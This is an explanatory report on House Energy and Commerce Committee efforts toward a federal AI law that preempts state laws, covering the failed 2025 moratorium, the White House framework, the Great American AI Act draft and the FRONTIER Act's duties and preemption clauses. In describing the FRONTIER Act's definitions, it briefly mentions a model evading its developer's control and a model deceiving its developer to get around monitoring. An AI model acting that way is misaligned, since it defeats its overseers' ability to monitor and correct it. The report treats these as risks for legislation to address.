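# The House Energy and Commerce Committee's efforts toward a federal AI law that overrides state laws

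## From the failed moratorium to a national framework

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence. States have written their own laws, and since 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee have tried to get Congress to override some of them. Their first attempt, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, passed the House, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Members of the committee then turned to a national AI law that would both set federal rules and displace certain state rules. That work produced two main texts in 2026: the Great American AI Act, a draft its sponsors published for comment in June, and the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that followed in July. Congress had passed neither by early December 2026.

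The House Energy and Commerce Committee dates from 1795 and is one of the oldest committees in the House. Its 54 members, 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats, oversee subjects ranging from drug regulation to pipelines. Its claim to jurisdiction over AI comes mainly through two subcommittees. The committee's *Subcommittee Resolution* (2025) assigns "technology generally" to the Subcommittee on Communications and Technology, and interstate commerce, consumer protection, consumer privacy and product liability to the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade. Nearly all of these subjects affect a company that sells an AI product in all fifty states.

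Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, has chaired the committee since January 2025 and as chairman has great influence over which bills it takes up. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sits on the commerce subcommittee. He helped lead the House's main study of AI policy and later released the June 2026 draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the same subcommittee.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

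Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It is based on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, where it does so without explicit words. The AI proposals rely on express preemption, so which state laws they would displace depends largely on the wording of a few clauses.

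Federal rules can leave states more or less room to set their own, as the minimum wage shows. The federal minimum is $7.25 an hour, and many states require more. The Department of Labor's *Minimum Wage* explains that when both laws apply to a worker, the employer owes the higher amount. The federal wage is therefore a floor that states may exceed. It would be a ceiling if Congress forbade states to require more than $7.25. The committee's 2025 AI proposal resembled a law that would stop states from enforcing their minimum-wage laws for ten years without setting a federal wage, so it was neither a floor nor a ceiling.

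### The ten-year moratorium

The committee published that proposal in May 2025, ahead of a drafting session on 13 May. It would have barred states and localities from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, by Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, explains the exceptions. States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like other technology with a comparable function, which probably included most civil rights and consumer protection law. They could also have kept laws that removed obstacles to AI. The ban would have applied to laws that single AI out, such as Colorado's act on high-risk AI systems. It would also have affected the comprehensive privacy laws of 19 states, most of which have provisions on automated decisions.

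The committee put the moratorium into a budget reconciliation bill, which Republicans could pass without Democratic votes because such bills cannot be filibustered and need only a simple majority in the Senate. Under the Byrd rule, however, senators can strike provisions from a reconciliation bill if their effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The committee therefore placed the moratorium beside $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. Zweifel-Keegan took the implied argument to be that conflicting state laws would slow the spread of the products the department meant to buy, and he expected critics to find this contrived. The use of a reconciliation bill may also help explain why the text offered nothing in place of the state laws, since a full set of federal AI rules would have had difficulty surviving the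 Byrd rule.

On 21 May, the day before the House voted, the commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation. Guthrie set out his aims in an opening statement, which the committee's vice chairman, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, delivered for him. *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's published record of the hearing, shows that the statement described a "patchwork" of state rules with differing definitions, requirements and enforcement. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January. Guthrie argued that startups, unlike large companies, could not afford to navigate fifty sets of rules, so the committee was working on a national framework. He did not want a "wild-west" environment, and he cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a new federal law against deepfake abuse, as a model because it aimed a narrow rule at a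 specific harm.

The count of 1,000 bills is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies have to obey only the bills that become law. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, also testified that about half of the states' proposals dealt with deepfakes, which Congress had just legislated on. Some Democrats also worried about a patchwork. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, pointed out that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had asked Congress to preempt his own state's AI act and had endorsed a moratorium. Trahan agreed that a patchwork was bad for innovation, businesses and consumers, but she opposed the moratorium because she thought it would give Congress one more reason not to act.

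Thierer cited as a precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing certain taxes on the internet. Zweifel-Keegan thought the comparison was imperfect. A tax on online sales is about as closely tied to interstate commerce as a state law can be, while a rule on how employers use software to screen applicants is less closely tied to it. The 1998 law also had an initial term of three years, compared with ten for the proposed AI moratorium.

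### What the Task Force had recommended

Both sides at the hearing also appealed to a report published on 17 December 2024 by the bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, which Obernolte had led with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The report had 253 pages and 15 chapters, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, as Iyer and Hendrix (2024) noted in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*.

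One chapter dealt with preemption. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, summarized it in a statement that a colleague read at the hearing. The Task Force found that preemption has benefits and drawbacks, and recommended that Congress conduct a study. It also advised Congress to be precise about definitions and scope if it did preempt state AI laws. So the Task Force left preemption open as an option without endorsing a general ban on state enforcement.

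Pallone opposed the moratorium, so he had reason to stress the cautious passages in the Task Force's report. But Thierer, who supported the moratorium, did not claim the Task Force's support on this point either. He cited the report as a sign that Congress could build a national policy. Pallone complained that Republicans were "touting" a document of broad concepts as though it could replace legislation. In his view, a preemption clause that followed the Task Force's advice would be part of a law governing AI and would apply only to what that law covered. The moratorium covered every AI or automated decision system and came without such a law.

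### The Senate vote

The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, almost entirely on party lines, as Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. By then, the bill's drafters had changed the moratorium. The main changes, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, were that the ban now applied to state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce and exempted laws that carry criminal penalties.

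In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that his version held $42 billion hostage, because states would have to give up either the money or the enforcement of their AI laws. Her statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with groups including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

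Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a shorter version, which Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* describes as a five-year pause with exemptions for certain state laws. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The margin overstates how many senators had opposed the moratorium all along. Cruz had been promoting it until that night, and the majority must include some senators who gave up on a losing provision.

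The opponents had objected for different reasons. State officials wanted to keep their existing laws, while Pallone and Trahan had complained above all that Republicans offered no national rules in exchange, which left room for a bargain. Cantwell said after the vote that it would let the parties work together on a federal framework. Supporters of preemption began to adopt this idea, at least in how they described their goal. Later in July, when presenting his administration's AI Action Plan, President Trump called for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. Guthrie had already spoken of a national framework in May, but now it was supposed to come together with preemption.

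### The defense bill and the executive order

Agreeing on federal rules takes time, so supporters of preemption first looked for another bill that could pass quickly. Late in 2025 they tried to add limits on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress reliably passes it. The attempt failed. According to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws*, preemption never officially made it into the bill, so the Senate did not have to strike it out as it had the moratorium.

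Trump acted on his own on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state's law, so Trump used the agencies to put pressure on states. He told the Attorney General to set up a litigation task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, for example as unconstitutional burdens on interstate commerce. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on that list would lose part of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. This revived a threat that had hurt the moratorium in the Senate. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

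Trump gave three reasons. He said that fifty different sets of state rules make compliance hard, particularly for startups. He argued that some states force ideological bias into AI models, and he cited Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might push models toward false answers. He also said that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders.

The important part for Congress was section 8, in which Trump instructed two advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. He told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, most matters of data center infrastructure, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

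### The White House recommendations of March 2026

The result appeared on 20 March 2026. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a four-page list of requests to Congress in seven parts, and it has no legal force, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out. (CSET is a policy research center at Georgetown University.)

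In general terms, the White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It then named three things states should not do:

- They should not regulate the development of AI at all, because development is "inherently interstate" and bears on foreign policy and national security.
- They should not unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it. On that principle, a state that lets an employer rank job applicants by hand might struggle to justify special duties for an employer that ranks them with software.
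- They should not penalize developers when a third party breaks the law with their model.

States could still apply their general laws, such as those against fraud and those protecting consumers and children, to AI companies. They would also keep their zoning powers, including over where data centers go, and would still control how their own governments use AI.

The wording on children changed between the December order and the March text. The order protected state AI laws "relating to" child safety. The March text calls for Congress to spare states' "generally applicable" laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A state law specifically on teenagers' use of AI companions easily fits the December wording. It may not fit the March wording, although another line there preserving "particular laws to protect children" could be read to cover it. Blackburn had turned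 against the moratorium over state laws of this kind.

The White House proposed few federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. It asked Congress to impose some duties on AI services that minors are likely to use, including age checks and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. For the most advanced models, it asked only that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand them and make plans for possible dangers, in consultation with developers. It did not want a new federal body to regulate AI. It also asked for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules, an idea Cruz had already put into his SANDBOX Act. If Congress had enacted the document as written, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build advanced models, and no federal safety requirement for those models would have replaced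 it.

Reactions were predictably divided. Roll Call quoted praise from NetChoice, an industry group, and criticism from Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carson, a former Democratic congressman, saw another chance for companies to launch harmful products "with no accountability". Republicans also disagreed with each other. Blackburn had released her own draft that week, with a legal "duty of care" to prevent harm to users, while the White House warned Congress against "open-ended liability".

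Guthrie answered the same day, jointly with Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and the chairmen of the Judiciary and Science committees, Jim Jordan and Brian Babin. Their statement, the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), welcomed the recommendations as a "roadmap" and promised to work "across the aisle" on a national framework that would give innovators certainty and protect consumers and children. It did not mention state laws or set a timetable. The promise to work with Democrats was a change from May 2025, when Republicans chose a procedure that required no Democratic votes.

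Eleven weeks later, on 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan, two members of Guthrie's committee, released the detailed House text, a discussion draft that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Obernolte called it a step toward "a clear federal framework" in a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), and he asked industry, researchers and the public for comments before he introduced a bill. In December 2024 he had backed the Task Force report's recommendation that Congress study preemption, and now he was proposing it. But his co-author was a Democrat, and unlike the moratorium, the draft contained federal rules for AI developers.

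## What the House bills would require of AI developers

On 23 July 2026, seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its part on advanced models as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Two other Republicans and two other Democrats co-sponsored it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill covers only the most advanced AI models and the worst harms they might cause. The June draft also covered topics such as workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted.

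The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the term "catastrophic risk" for those harms. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
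- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Hiring software that discriminates against thousands of applicants does none of these, so the bill's duties would not cover it.

### Which companies the bill covers

The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". Two higher tiers depend on money, which the bill measures over the previous 36 months and across affiliated companies:

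- A large frontier developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

A company has to pass both tests to move up. One that spent $30 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would stay in the "large" tier. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

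### What each tier must do

All frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and the results of any assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers could black out trade secrets and security details, but they would have to give a reason and send the full version to the Commerce Department, where a new Under Secretary for AI Security would run the system.

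They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control over a model, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. When an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

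Large frontier developers would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework would explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the model's weights from theft. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for it. Once a year, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company would check whether it had followed its framework, and the company would have to publish the audit report, with redactions. Large developers would also have to register with the Under Secretary and normally send a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A company can use a powerful model internally long before releasing it, and a duty that began only at release would not cover that period.

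Very large frontier developers must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The annual audit checks only whether a company keeps its promises, so a company could pass it by promising little. The IVO judges whether those promises, and the company's actual practices, reduce catastrophic risk enough. For example, if a company's framework promises to test before each release whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor checks that the company ran the test, while the IVO can also judge whether the test was hard enough to expose a dangerous model.

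### How an IVO would judge

The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The standard sets no fixed limit on risk, so a model that might greatly speed up medical research could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

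The bill does not explain how to compare such benefits with a small chance of mass death. Each IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a license, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Two licensed IVOs might therefore disagree about the same model, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

An IVO must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will address any recommended corrections, and the IVO has another seven days to judge whether that is enough. If new information overturns an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must file a supplementary report within seven days. If the IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

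Fathom, a nonprofit that says it takes no corporate donations, developed and promoted this model of private verification. The model's weakness is that IVOs would need business from the companies they judge. To limit this problem, the bill would require an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to disclose its funding sources. An IVO could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent in practice.

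However, the bill shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may encourage organizations to enter a new and risky business, but it leaves the loss of a license as the main penalty for careless work.

### Emergency orders and penalties

The Secretary of Commerce could act in two stages to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

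The first stage is a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue after a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too immediate. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and issue a decision within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

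The Secretary can then issue a final order, but only with a written finding that explains the facts and reasons for the order. A final order expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift an order early if the risk has passed.

Developers would have less protection in court than at the hearing. No court could review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose the use of its model for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. After a final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but the court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. In return, no federal official, including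 the President, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this process.

A developer that breaches the reporting, framework or audit rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The same maximum applies to very large developers that fail to hire or cooperate with an IVO. Failing to register costs $10,000 a day. Violating an emergency order costs up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator can go to prison for up to ten years. The US Attorney General enforces all of these rules. State attorneys general can opt in to receive reports and bring their own suits for civil penalties, except over emergency orders. A federal suit over the same violations puts a state's suit on hold.

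### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical companies, Tern, Marlow and Corvid, have each trained one frontier model. Over the past three years, Tern earned $30 million and spent $400 million on AI development, Marlow earned $2 billion and spent $6 billion, and Corvid earned $40 billion and spent $60 billion. Each discovers that an outsider has copied its model's weights.

All three must report the theft within 72 hours. Tern, which is in the lowest tier, has no published framework to follow or auditor to satisfy. But if it reports ten days late, the penalty could reach $10 million, a third of its revenue over three years.

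Marlow is a large frontier developer, so its framework has to describe how it protects model weights and responds to incidents. Its next annual audit will examine whether Marlow followed the framework.

Corvid also has an IVO because it is a very large developer. If the IVO decides that the theft invalidates its last favorable assessment, it has seven days to file a new report. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time. The IVO might also refer the case to the Secretary for an emergency order, which could restrict what Corvid does with the model but would do little about the thief's copy.

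### The problem with counting operations

All of these duties depend on the 10^26 threshold, and developers can now build leading models without reaching it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. The LessWrong user backslashN added in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's figure includes the training that follows the initial run. The bill counts that training too, so different counting methods do not explain why these models fall below the threshold.

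A company that has ever trained a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A reply to the LessWrong post argued that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than that. If they did, Anthropic is covered and, given its size, presumably belongs to the top tier. It would have to publish a framework, undergo audits and hire an IVO.

Anthropic's framework would have to cover only its frontier models. For a Claude model below the frontier threshold, Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report or report a theft of the weights. An emergency order could not name such a model directly and would apply to it only if it were linked to a covered model, for example if, after the order took effect, the developer trained it largely on the covered model's outputs.

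A company that kept every model below 10^26 operations would have none of the bill's duties, however much it earned or spent, because the money tests apply only to companies that have already passed the computing test.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions a power to increase the thresholds but none to lower them, and the bill's text confirms this. Every two years the Under Secretary must consider whether "an increase is warranted". The instructions for that review are odd because they tell the Under Secretary to take into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms when aiming for the level that captures models presenting catastrophic risk. Such advances let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but only Congress could do that.

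One reason to use a computing threshold is that developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts. Another is that a high threshold spares small companies and university researchers. If officials can only raise the threshold, these groups also know that officials will not extend the rules to them later, but the bill's coverage is likely to shrink as training methods improve.

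### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on advanced AI models covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. New York's RAISE Act covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Of the three laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

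| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Frameworks and audits due a year after enactment |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for large developers |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, for large developers |

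The FRONTIER Act combines New York's reporting deadline with an annual audit like the one in Illinois. Its provisions for IVOs and emergency orders go further. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Trahan's office, lists transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection as what the June draft took from the three states. The FRONTIER Act omits whistleblower protection, although California's law includes it.

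### What changed between June and July

The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), had a section that protected AI whistleblowers from retaliation. The July bill would let any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee who did so. This channel is not meant for other violations, such as a false statement in a transparency report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

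The sponsors also narrowed the group of companies that need an IVO. The June draft required every large frontier developer to have one, then defined as a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company that earns $600 million a year would have needed an IVO under the draft but not under the July bill, because its three-year revenue of $1.8 billion is too low. However, the July bill requires frameworks and audits from some companies that the draft's revenue test would have missed, such as a startup that spends billions and has only begun to sell its products.

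The administering office also changed. Under the June draft, it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models and develops voluntary standards. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, up from the current $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. The July bill never mentions CAISI and gives its work to the new Under Secretary. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's office only in a definition, without the draft's funding or hiring powers. The bill lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

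A lack of money and staff at the new office could delay the bill's most ambitious part, the duty of very large developers to hire an IVO. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, IVO licenses and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on work. If licensing that IVO took three years, the duty would begin after four years at the earliest.

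### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update would provide for corrective orders and reports of near misses, and strengthen independent evaluation.

Corrective orders would address a gap in the July bill, which penalizes a developer for failing to answer its IVO's recommendations but not for rejecting them. The Secretary can issue an emergency order only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. A company with inadequate safeguards could therefore leave them unchanged if no such risk was imminent, though the IVO's criticism would be public.

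The July bill requires developers to report unauthorized access to a model's weights, but not attempts stopped by a last safeguard. A failed attempt might reveal the same security weakness as a successful one, and other developers might have that weakness too. Reports of these near misses would give officials earlier warning.

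## Which state laws the bills would block

The sponsors want states to give up some power over AI developers in exchange for these federal duties. The amount changed considerably between June and November 2026. The June draft would block state laws on how companies develop AI models. The FRONTIER Act would block state laws on a short list of subjects, and Trahan's November revision would let states keep rules stricter than the federal ones.

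### Three versions of the clause

The June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would bar states from passing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before deploying a model, such as training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. The ban applies to every AI model, but the draft's main federal duties apply only to companies with frontier models. States could therefore not regulate how a company trains a small model, and the new federal safety rules would not cover it either.

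States could still regulate what happens after a company deploys a model, including how businesses sell and use AI products. They would keep their general laws and common-law remedies, such as lawsuits over defective products. The ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

The FRONTIER Act takes a different approach. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

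- disclosure of catastrophic risks and how developers manage them
- outside audits and verification of that work
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

The bill expressly exempts general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors from harmful AI, and rules for a state government's own AI. The ban has no expiration date, so it would last until Congress changed it.

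Under Trahan's November summary, the federal rules would be a minimum, and stronger state standards would remain in force. The bill text would need to define "stronger". California's deadline for incident reports is looser than the July bill's, but California protects whistleblowers, which the bill does not. A court would need to know whether to compare the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

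### What counts as a "new" obligation

The FRONTIER Act does not define "new", and whether it would block three state laws may depend on what the word means. California's SB 53 was already in force when Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. If "new" means adopted after the federal law, the bill would block only later state laws. If it means in addition to the federal requirements, the bill would block the existing laws wherever their requirements differ from the federal ones.

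A summary from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, names all three laws as the clause's targets, which is good evidence of what the sponsors intended. But the summary does not bind a judge, and the July bill omits the June draft's language forbidding states to "continue in effect" a blocked law. California would therefore have a plausible argument for continuing to enforce SB 53. The sponsors could remove the doubt by deleting "new" or naming the three laws in the bill.

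### Six laws under each version

The table shows how each version would affect three California statutes, two other kinds of state law, and a hypothetical law that requires safety tests before release. The hiring law in the table applies only to employers that use screening software. The November column assumes the revision keeps the July bill's exemptions.

| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act | November revision |
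|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013: training data summaries | Blocked | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| SB 942: watermarks | Partly blocked | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| SB 53: frontier model safety | Blocked, at least in its main parts | Sponsors intend to block most of it, but "new" creates doubt | Stronger parts survive |
| Chatbot law protecting minors | Uncertain | Survives | Survives |
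| AI hiring discrimination law | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |
| Safety tests before release | Blocked | Uncertain | Probably survives |

AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the June draft would block this law because the law applies to companies of every size, while the sponsors wanted to limit transparency duties to frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Charlie Bullock (2026) also expects the draft to block AB 2013. The FRONTIER Act would block a required disclosure about training only if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk, and a list of the books and images in a training set usually does not.

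SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. Trahan's office says the June draft would block part of this law but does not say which part. A developer can train a model to embed a watermark or add one with separate software after the model produces an image. Only the training method clearly involves development. Under the draft, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have written voluntary standards instead. The FRONTIER Act's three areas do not include watermarks.

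Trahan's office uses "federalize" instead of "preempt" for SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Roll Call noted that the June clause does not make this distinction. States would lose the power to enforce these laws, as they would with AB 2013, but similar federal rules would replace them. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive under the FRONTIER Act even if the rest of SB 53 did not, because retaliation against employees is not one of the three areas.

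Neither House text would block a hiring law that regulates only employers. The June draft could block one that also imposes duties on the company that built the software. Bullock expects that draft to block some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions and Colorado's SB 189, the milder replacement for the state's earlier law on algorithmic bias. The FRONTIER Act would not block such laws because hiring discrimination is not a catastrophic risk.

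A hypothetical state law might require developers to test, before releasing a model, whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. The June draft would clearly block this law, because the draft's definition of development includes deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The FRONTIER Act would not expressly block it, because its clause covers duties to disclose information, hire an auditor or report an incident, but not a duty on developers to run their own tests. The Act would block a requirement to publish the results, so a state might be able to require a test but not learn the results. Developers could still argue that the testing duty obstructs the federal system and that federal law displaces it by implication.

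The FRONTIER Act may also block more state laws than its sponsors intend. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that loose drafting could extend the ban to laws protecting patients and consumers. The wording on incident reports supports his warning, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" whether or not they are catastrophic. The ban could therefore block a state law requiring developers of diagnostic AI to report errors that injure patients. His warning is less convincing for disclosures and audits, where the bill limits the ban to catastrophic risk.

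### Why development and deployment are hard to separate

It is unclear whether the June draft would block state chatbot laws, because a rule about a product's behavior can force a company to change how it trains the model. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm in conversations with teenagers. The rule applies after deployment, which the draft leaves to the states. A company might comply by adding a filter to the finished product, but if the filter missed too many harmful replies, the company would have to retrain the model.

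Lawyers disagree about such cases. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*, an analysis from the law firm DLA Piper, expect the draft to leave laws on companion chatbots unaffected. Bullock is less sure, citing Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. It regulates chatbot operators, but they might realistically be able to comply only by changing how the chatbots are trained.

The phrase "specifically regulating" is hard to interpret partly because no existing preemption law uses it, according to Bullock. He compares it with two more familiar phrases. A ban on state laws "relating to" AI development would block far more, including laws with only a loose connection to it. A ban on laws that "expressly" regulate development would block less, because a state could avoid it by leaving development out of the text. Bullock thinks courts would probably consider both a law's wording and its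 practical effect.

He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court case about California's ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had regulated sales instead, but the Court held that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. In the same way, a state that banned the sale of untested AI models would in effect order developers to test them.

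The comparison favors preemption but is not conclusive. Bullock acknowledges that the meat law had broader preemption language. The June draft also expressly protects state laws on "offering" and "distribution", so a state defending its chatbot law would have a better argument than California had for its pork ban.

Companies also keep training models after they release them. Under the June draft, anyone who fine-tunes a model becomes the developer of the new version. A bank that fine-tunes a model to assess loan applications is therefore both a user of the original and the developer of its own version. A state rule on how the bank must fine-tune the model could count as a rule on development, but a rule on how it treats applicants would not.

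The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem because it blocks state laws based on their subject. It also removes the doubt about children's chatbots by protecting laws on minors, whether or not those laws affect training.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a national rule want to spare developers from conflicting state requirements. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office describes the FRONTIER Act as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports a similar argument for a single federal baseline.

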